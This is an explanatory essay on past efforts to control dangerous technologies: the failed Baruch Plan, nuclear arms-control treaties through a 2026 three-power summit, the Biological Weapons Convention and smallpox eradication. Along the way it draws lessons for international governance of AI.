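The Soviet case supports only part of this argument. Moscow had the detailed design by October 1945 but did not test a bomb until August 1949, because it also needed uranium, reactors and factories. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years. So a leader can stay several years ahead even if its idea leaks within months, provided the technology is hard enough to build. An AI company's lead might likewise depend both on keeping secrets and on whether its rivals have enough compute.

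Ord also acknowledges that the Soviet Union was unusually good at spying. It had an established network and many sympathisers in the West, and it was a wartime ally for most of the period. The other powers spied surprisingly little on each other's programmes. He still expects espionage to remain effective and hard to stop.

The most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on a weapon that might never work. The United States revealed this by bombing Hiroshima, and the Soviet programme expanded immediately afterwards.

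### Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr opposed scientific secrecy on principle and proposed almost the opposite of Szilárd's approach. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and to start negotiating joint control while the three countries were still allies. His July 1944 memorandum for President Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. It left out how anyone would check compliance, what would happen to existing plants, and in what order countries would act.

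Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Churchill rejected the idea outright. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe think Bohr only believed he had, and that he mainly left Roosevelt with the impression that Bohr might be a security risk. Their version seems more likely, because Roosevelt was known for avoiding disagreement face to face and raising his objections later with confidants.

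In hindsight, the offer would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already supplying much of the information. Ord doubts that anyone can say whether it would have prevented the Cold War. Stalin would have had to agree to stop his own programme, but he never received the offer.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

American officials did little serious planning for international control until after Hiroshima, partly because so few of them had known about the bomb. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had at first hoped to trade atomic information for a more liberal Soviet government. By September 1945 he had dropped that condition and proposed an agreement under which the Soviet Union would not develop atomic weapons, and the West would share peaceful technology and promise not to use the bomb. He had no plan for checking or enforcing the agreement.

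In November Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, suggested proceeding in stages: scientific information first, then inspections, and finally the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out what the United States should propose there. Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory at Los Alamos, was the committee's leading consultant.

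The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would not work. A government could run a reactor for electricity and divert some of the material to weapons, and inspectors would have to catch it every time. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and other dangerous facilities. Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research under licence. Since no government would have a legitimate reason to mine or refine uranium itself, doing so would be a warning sign.

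The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no one country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

The report had two serious weaknesses. It relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, or mixing in another form of uranium or plutonium so that the fuel would run a power station but not readily make a bomb. Scientists criticised the idea as soon as the report became public, and it has never worked well enough. The report also left open whether the Authority would destroy America's bombs or keep them, probably because supporters of the plan disagreed.

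### Baruch's changes and the Soviet counterproposal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the existing report and changed its plan. His version left mining and refining to private companies and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include atomic attack. It also removed the veto on atomic matters, so that a permanent member of the UN Security Council could not block its own punishment. Baruch insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first.

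He presented the plan in June 1946. Days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a plan that reversed the order.

| Plan | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal | Information, then plants, in stages; bombs last, with no date for ending production | Information, then mines and plants, in stages | International ownership of dangerous facilities |
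| Baruch | Little in the early stages; bomb production could continue through most of the process | Information about its resources at the very start | Punishment that no country could veto |
| Gromyko | All its bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect | The right to make bombs | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, explained the problem with the order of steps in Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union had only "two cards" in the negotiation: America's ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium reserves. Baruch was asking Moscow to reveal both immediately, after which Washington could decide whether to carry on. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Gromyko's plan similarly exposed the United States, which would have had to destroy its arsenal before it could be confident that nobody else was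 building one.

Much of the public argument was about the Security Council veto, which mattered less. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a major power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not that power vetoed a resolution.

In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it. The American and Soviet weapons programmes continued throughout the talks. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

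### Why the Soviet Union refused

Stalin probably would not have accepted any version of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe base this judgement on historians of the Soviet programme, including David Holloway and Vladislav Zubok. Stalin had committed himself after August 1945 to building a bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin knew Truman would not give his up either, which suggests that distrust was part of the reason. Historians also have much less evidence about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

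Another explanation is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, which is what Boudreaux and colleagues concluded in a 2025 study that Hatz summarises. There is good evidence for this from the time. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Dmitri Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, predicted that any international authority would "in reality" probably be American, and the United States and its allies did dominate the UN.

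Inspection would have been dangerous for the Soviet Union even if the inspectors were honest, because a survey thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and by 1949 the military analyst George Eliot was calling for an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspections that would have satisfied one side without seeming a mortal threat to the other.

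American politics made the offer worse. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring turned the public against sharing anything. Baruch appointed friends who knew little about atomic energy as his advisers. His team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades.

Secrecy encouraged that confidence. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away, although Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium ore and lacked the technology to exploit it quickly. He also relied on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and other officials could not question his estimate because they didn't know what it was based on.

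Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. A fairer order of steps would have answered *Pravda*'s complaint, but Stalin would still have had to admit inspectors and stop his programme. American politics explains the terms of the offer better than it explains the Soviet refusal. Nobody knows what would have happened if Washington had offered an even exchange, because it never did. The argument that Stalin would have refused that too rests on what historians have learned about his intentions, and the vote on Baruch's plan adds little to it.

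### Lessons for AI, from a single case

Researchers conclude that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable. Hatz notes that some people have already revived the idea of an Acheson–Lilienthal authority for AI. The opening in 1946 was short. Hiroshima was bombed in August 1945, the Acheson–Lilienthal report was ready the following March, and Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946. Officials spent much of that time working out what to propose, so anyone who hopes to use a similar opening for AI would benefit from having a detailed plan before it comes.

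The opportunity for international control also depended on unusual conditions. A world war had just ended, people had seen what the bomb did to two cities, and governments were already creating new international institutions. With AI, there might be no comparable demonstration of the danger before a disaster.

Boudreaux and colleagues draw a different lesson, that rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it freezes one country's technological lead. They contrast the Baruch Plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The lesson is plausible for AI, but the events of 1946 support it less than they seem to, because Stalin might have refused even a fair plan.

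Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted controls may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957 with partial measures against the spread of weapons. Governments were able to agree on limited controls after the more ambitious plan failed, but this history does not show whether those controls were enough.

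All these lessons come from one episode, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed how it ended. Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend learning from how people made decisions rather than from the final result. In January 1946, for example, American military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven, because secrecy had kept the true number from them. That would have been a problem whether or not the negotiations succeeded.

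## What did nuclear arms control achieve, and what is left of it?

For sixteen years after the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to almost no restraints on their nuclear weapons. In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks both governments prepared for war. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

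The two leaders had needed hours to exchange messages, because staff had to encode, send, decode and translate each one. In June 1963 their governments agreed on a hotline, a direct teletype link between the capitals. It didn't limit either side's weapons, so it required little trust. Limits began two months later with a ban on most kinds of nuclear test, and more treaties followed over the next half-century. The last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

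### What each treaty limited

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it. France and China refused, and kept testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Negotiators had hoped to ban underground tests too, but they couldn't agree on inspections to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The ban on open-air tests needed no inspections, because fallout drifts across borders and other countries can detect it.

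The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but testing continued underground. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its 1,030 tests after 1963.

| Period | Confirmed nuclear tests, all countries |
|---|---|
| 1945–49 | 7 |
| 1950s | 291 |
| 1960s | 706 |
| 1970s | 550 |
| 1980s | 439 |
| 1990s | 57 |
| 2000s | 2 |
| 2010s | 4 |
| 2020s so far | 0 |

The steep fall in nuclear testing began when Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in 1991 and Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests a year later. Governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only in 1996. It has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, the only confirmed tests since then have been by India, Pakistan and North Korea.

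The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries. Carl Robichaud describes the bargain in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Countries that had already tested a weapon agreed not to share the technology, and the rest agreed not to acquire one and to accept IAEA safeguards. In exchange, the countries without weapons would get help with civilian nuclear power, and the nuclear-armed countries promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline.

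The other main treaties were between Washington and Moscow, and mostly concerned missiles and bombers that could reach the other's territory.

| Agreement | What it limited | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles, to two sites per country (later one) with 100 interceptors each | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen for five years | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept to it |
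| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 long-range launchers and bombers each, later 2,250 | Never ratified; United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Expired in 2009 |
| START II, 1993 | Deeper cuts, and no land-based missiles with several warheads | Never took effect; Russia withdrew in 2002 |
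| SORT, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each | Replaced by New START in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Expired in February 2026 |

The United States and the Soviet Union chose to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles by limiting their defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Without such limits, a country might risk striking first if it could shoot down most of its rival's surviving missiles, and the rival would build more missiles to get through.

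SALT I froze the number of launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted several warheads to each missile. The world's stock of warheads rose from under 40,000 in 1970 to its peak in 1986. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was the first to abolish an entire class of nuclear missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. New START continued mutual inspections, allowing each side up to 18 a year (Outlook India, 2026).

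### Did the treaties shrink the arsenals?

The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell by an estimated 83%, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). Kristensen and colleagues object when officials credit the reduction to recent agreements, because most of it happened in the 1990s. That timing rules out New START as the main cause, but not START I, which dates from 1991.

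There are better reasons to doubt that treaties caused most of the reductions. None of them limited a country's total number of warheads. The American stockpile fell from 31,255 in 1967 to about 22,000 in 1989, while no treaty in force capped warheads at all, as the military retired weapons it no longer wanted. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Gorbachev replied within days with similar cuts, and neither leader waited for a treaty or inspectors.

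Still, the treaties had some effects of their own. When the Soviet Union broke up, it left nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. A 1992 addition to START I committed all three to give the weapons up and join the NPT, which they did in return for economic and security assistance. New START's limit may also have held Russia's numbers down. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, one fewer than the treaty allowed. Russia might have chosen that number anyway, but it seems to have been planning around the limit.

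The end of the Cold War probably accounts for more of the reduction than any treaty does. The treaties gave each government reliable knowledge of the other's forces, so it didn't have to plan for the worst case, and they made it harder to build up forces quietly. That is a real achievement, but a much smaller one than the full 83% reduction.

The total number of warheads is now a poor measure of the danger. It fell by 144 over the latest year, but the number available for use rose by 141, to 9,745, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts this as the ninth annual increase in a row. The total is falling only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling retired weapons, and SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, expects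 that warheads will soon be added faster than they are dismantled. Kristensen and colleagues think China, India, North Korea, Pakistan, Britain and possibly Russia are adding to their stockpiles. New START covered none of these countries except Russia.

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might be able to have them by the 1970s. A secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had listed eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The other four never built any. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and only two of them, Pakistan and North Korea, were neither on McNamara's list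 nor already armed.

Kennedy made his forecast while arguing for a test ban, and he was describing a world without one. The gap between forecast and outcome could therefore mean that agreements worked, or that the forecast was always too pessimistic. The Central Intelligence Agency was pessimistic even with the NPT in force. After India's test, it listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentives to build a bomb.

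The cost and difficulty of building nuclear weapons explain less than people expected about why so few countries have them. Pakistan and North Korea built them despite being poor, while about two dozen other countries probably could but have not. In Asterisk's account, the main reason is that almost every government weighed the benefits against the drawbacks and decided it was better off without them.

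Alliances affected whether countries built nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and in the 1970s and 1980s Washington used the threat of withdrawing its support to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The Soviet Union restrained its own allies. But Britain and France had American protection and built bombs anyway, and Sweden gave up its plans without belonging to any alliance.

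The NPT was weak at first, and Robichaud compares it to "a white picket fence". France and China stayed out until 1992. The other absentees included Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, several of which had active weapons programmes. India's test in 1974 alarmed the other powers into doing more. Countries that sold nuclear equipment agreed on which exports required safeguards, the IAEA hired more inspectors, and NPT membership rose from 46 to 91 by 1975. It is now 191. Some governments also used force, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

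Treaties could also help neighbours who were arming out of fear of each other. In 1967 Latin American countries began signing an agreement to keep the region free of nuclear weapons, which all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. Argentina and Brazil had both been working on sensitive nuclear technology, and each could give it up more easily once the other did.

The treaties cannot explain decisions governments made before 1968, and they did not stop governments determined to cheat. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as an NPT member, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many more countries were undecided, and for them membership made a bomb harder to pursue and easier to do without. That probably prevented some programmes, but nobody has a good way to count them.

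### Why nobody has used one since 1945

The usual explanation for the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is deterrence, meaning that no government attacks if it expects devastating retaliation. This fits the relationship between Washington and Moscow, but not the wars in which a nuclear power fought an enemy without the bomb. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. Robichaud points to a taboo that grew as people learned what had happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But leaders may also have seen little military use for such weapons against guerrillas, or feared that the other superpower would respond. Any of these reasons could explain the restraint in those wars, so it doesn't prove that the taboo was the cause.

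Luck is another candidate, and two incidents show what it means.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the message apparently never reached the crew. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were nearly flat and the temperature inside was above 45°C. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, calmed him down, but Arkhipov could as easily have sailed on one of the other three submarines sent to Cuba.

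Accounts differ on how close Savitsky came to firing. Arkhipov said the danger was greatest after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain could have taken this for an attack. Some other veterans doubted Orlov's story.

The second incident was on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm without being sure. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov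 could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm an attack.

In both cases the outcome depended partly on which officer was present, which no policy had arranged. War need not have been likely either time. If ten such incidents each had a 90% chance of ending safely, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 35%, but the survivors would have the same record of peace as people whose safeguards could never fail. Deterrence may have helped too, since Arkhipov and Petrov both knew what a nuclear exchange would mean. The hotline was no use to either man. A submarine crew that knew the American signals, or a satellite operator who could check for notice of a launch, would have depended less on good judgement under pressure.

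### Did agreement require mutual vulnerability?

Boudreaux and colleagues claim that the NPT had to wait until the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, which can be tested against the dates. According to Hatz's summary, both superpowers also had to see an advantage in stopping the spread of the bomb.

The order of events fits the idea that mutual vulnerability encouraged arms control. In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and no Soviet weapon could reach American territory. By 1962 the Soviet Union had a few dozen long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States but enough to destroy several American cities. Serious talks on the NPT began in 1965, and by the time countries signed it in 1968 the Soviet Union had hundreds of these missiles. The ABM Treaty is even stronger evidence, since its purpose was to keep both countries vulnerable.

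But each superpower had reason to keep the bomb from third countries whether or not it was vulnerable to the other, and the same dates fit that explanation too. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, a few months before the talks became serious, and Moscow was worried that West Germany might be next. By then, the two superpowers had also been vulnerable to each other for a few years without such a treaty.

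The argument applies less well to the other signatories. The NPT locked in the advantage of five countries, much as the Baruch Plan would have done for one, yet more than 180 others joined. Those countries were not in a standoff of mutual destruction with the nuclear powers. They joined because they wanted their neighbours to stay without nuclear weapons, wanted civilian nuclear technology, or had an ally that insisted.

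Vulnerability is also not enough to sustain an agreement. Russia and the United States can still destroy each other, but they no longer have a treaty that limits their long-range weapons. Mutual vulnerability seems important for agreements in which two rivals limit themselves, and less important for agreements to keep a weapon from others. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and the benefits of restraint. Given the history of the NPT, more modest cooperation may be possible before then, with rivals continuing to compete but working together to keep dangerous technology from third parties.

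### How the limits fell away

President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because he wanted defences against smaller powers such as North Korea. Russia abandoned START II the next day. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after years of American complaints that Russia had built a missile the treaty prohibited. Russia denied this. American officials also disliked that the treaty left China free to build such missiles.

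New START broke down more gradually. Covid stopped the inspections in 2020, and the two countries never resumed them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and both sides stopped exchanging data on their deployed forces. They said they would still respect the limits, but each now had to rely largely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

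When New START was about to expire, Putin offered to keep observing its main limits. President Trump turned the offer down, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new agreement that included China. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball criticises Trump for letting the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor. By December the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China.

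The NPT is still in force, but its members find it hard to agree on anything new. They review it at a conference every five years or so, and the one that ended on 22 May 2026 failed to adopt a final document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, proposed four versions, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) traces the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. The nuclear powers had already resisted significant new steps on disarmament.

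Kimball, in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes the rejected text as a very modest document that would have reaffirmed the treaty and what members had agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that members had never before failed three times in a row. Members are still bound by the treaty after a failed conference, but the failure makes the promise of disarmament harder to believe, and the countries without weapons gave up the bomb partly in return for that promise.

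The long pause in testing is under strain too. Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban in 2023. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary soon said this would not involve nuclear explosions. American officials have accused China of resuming tests, which China denies. Officials from the two countries met quietly during 2026 to discuss the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Such disputes are hard to settle from a distance because monitoring stations can miss a very small underground explosion.

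### The Shenzhen meeting

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. Nuclear weapons are the last of the four points in their declaration, after oil supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no limits or timetable. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

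Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Kimball adds that in 2022 those powers expressed a desire for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons, which is missing from the Shenzhen text. The same five have held a regular nuclear dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

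China's main objection to limits is that the arsenals are unequal. It has about 620 warheads, compared with 5,420 for Russia and 5,042 for the United States. When New START expired, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China's forces were "not on the same level" and that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage. On the morning of the summit, Trump said that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if it stopped its build-up. That would leave the United States with about 3,000 warheads, still roughly five times China's number.

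Washington pays more attention to the trend. China has added about 100 warheads a year since 2023. At that rate it would take about 44 years to match today's American total, but only about nine to reach a total of 1,550, the number New START allowed each side to deploy. China can reasonably say that it is far behind, but American planners also have reason to worry about facing two large rivals in the 2030s. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat China's old condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. That is weak evidence of a change in policy.

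Supporters of small steps would leave limits on weapon numbers for later. *From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European think tank ECFR, suggests that the United States, Russia and China warn each other before launching certain missiles and space rockets. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, but the United States and China have none with each other. China has rejected calls for new agreements, though it voluntarily gave notice of missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. It could also set up a permanently staffed crisis centre like those in the United States and Russia. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure Russia that the American military alert was not aimed at it.

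A more ambitious idea is for each country to voluntarily limit itself to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has, so it could accept the limit without giving anything up. But without a way to check compliance, the arrangement could quickly become unstable.

Launch notifications and a reliable channel between capitals would help with the kind of confusion Petrov faced, and neither requires equal arsenals. They would not stop arsenals from growing, so Kimball wants the five powers to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. Even talks are hard to sustain. China and the United States discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai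 quoted in Outlook India, favours regular talks and a pause in testing, and expects informal restraint rather than a treaty in the near term.

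## Have states kept biological dangers in check?

A government that wants a nuclear weapon needs uranium and large industrial plants, which outsiders have a fair chance of noticing. A biological weapon can start with a small sample of bacteria and the same steel tanks that companies use to make vaccines, so a ban is much harder to check. States have cooperated against biological dangers by banning weapons, fighting diseases together and limiting risky research, with very different results.

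### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons whatever other countries did. His advisers saw little military use for weapons that acted slowly and might infect the attacker's own side. They also didn't want poorer countries to copy a cheap means of mass killing. Nixon's decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972.

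Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers equipment to deliver them as weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war. The BWC defines what it bans by purpose and doesn't list organisms, so it covers pathogens that nobody had made in 1972. But this makes cheating hard to prove. A laboratory may lawfully keep anthrax to test a vaccine, so an inspector who found some would have to work out what the staff meant to do with it.

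The BWC has no inspectors. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections, as it had in 1946, and Western governments agreed to a treaty without them, partly because they had decided that biological weapons weren't worth having. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, to hide a much larger weapons programme. By some estimates the programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak, working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated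 meat, and some Western scientists found this believable.

Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia then let British and American experts visit some civilian sites, but it never opened its main military laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

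Some Soviet participants later said they had assumed Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The convention gave Washington no agreed way to prove otherwise, so the lack of inspections may have encouraged the cheating as well as hidden it.

Members spent six years negotiating a protocol to fill the gap. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors could easily miss a real weapons laboratory while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of defensive military research. Their concern about missed weapons work was reasonable for small laboratories, where staff can clean a tank before visitors arrive. It is weaker for anything the size of Biopreparat, which would have been much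 harder to hide from regular visitors.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1993 ban on chemical weapons, shows what the BWC lacks. The OPCW has roughly 500 staff and a budget of about €80 million a year, while the BWC has a support unit of four people and a total budget of about $2 million a year. By July 2023, OPCW inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical stockpiles that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. They could not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, but they could collect evidence and say who was responsible. The same methods would work less well in biology, because a country that cheats can destroy its germs and then grow a new supply from a small sample.

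The BWC now binds 189 states (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026), which are trying again to strengthen it before a review conference in 2027. After a negotiating session in August, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported that only five days of talks remained to finish recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification (*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). NTI saw the clearest progress on a body to track new science. Delegations remained divided over exports. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

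The list of threats has also grown. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures should cover threats to agriculture and risks that AI makes worse, as well as traditional threats.

The Biological Weapons Convention has probably done some good. No government now openly defends having biological weapons, and one that wants them has to work in secret, which makes it harder to test them or train troops to use them. But most of the countries that gave them up thought they were of little use, and the Soviet Union, which badly wanted them, kept them for two decades after signing.

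### How smallpox disappeared

The Soviet Union was also one of the most generous partners in the eradication of smallpox. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, its deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate the disease. The first campaign had too little money. In 1966 WHO's members approved a stronger one by a margin of two votes, and Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, ran it from 1967. Smallpox was then infecting at least 10 million people a year and killing about two million.

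The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine over two decades. The United States paid for campaigns in twenty countries of West and Central Africa and supplied many of the experts. The vaccine came as a dry powder that survived tropical heat, and a new forked needle used a quarter of the usual dose.

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every country affected by smallpox. In Nigeria, where vaccine was short, an American doctor named William Foege tried a method that needed less of it. His team looked for each new case, isolated the patient and vaccinated the people nearby, so that the virus had nobody left to infect. The method worked, and health workers then used it elsewhere, including in India, where they searched for cases from house to house.

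The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977. A laboratory in Birmingham, England, was probably the source of a fatal infection the following year, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million from 1967, and countries where the disease was still spreading paid roughly two-thirds of that. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year on domestic vaccination and border checks, so it soon recovered what it had contributed.

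Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. It infected only humans, its rash was easy to recognise, and people rarely passed it on before they looked ill. One vaccination gave years of protection. An earlier WHO campaign against malaria, which mosquitoes carry, failed, and a campaign against polio that began in 1988 still hasn't finished.

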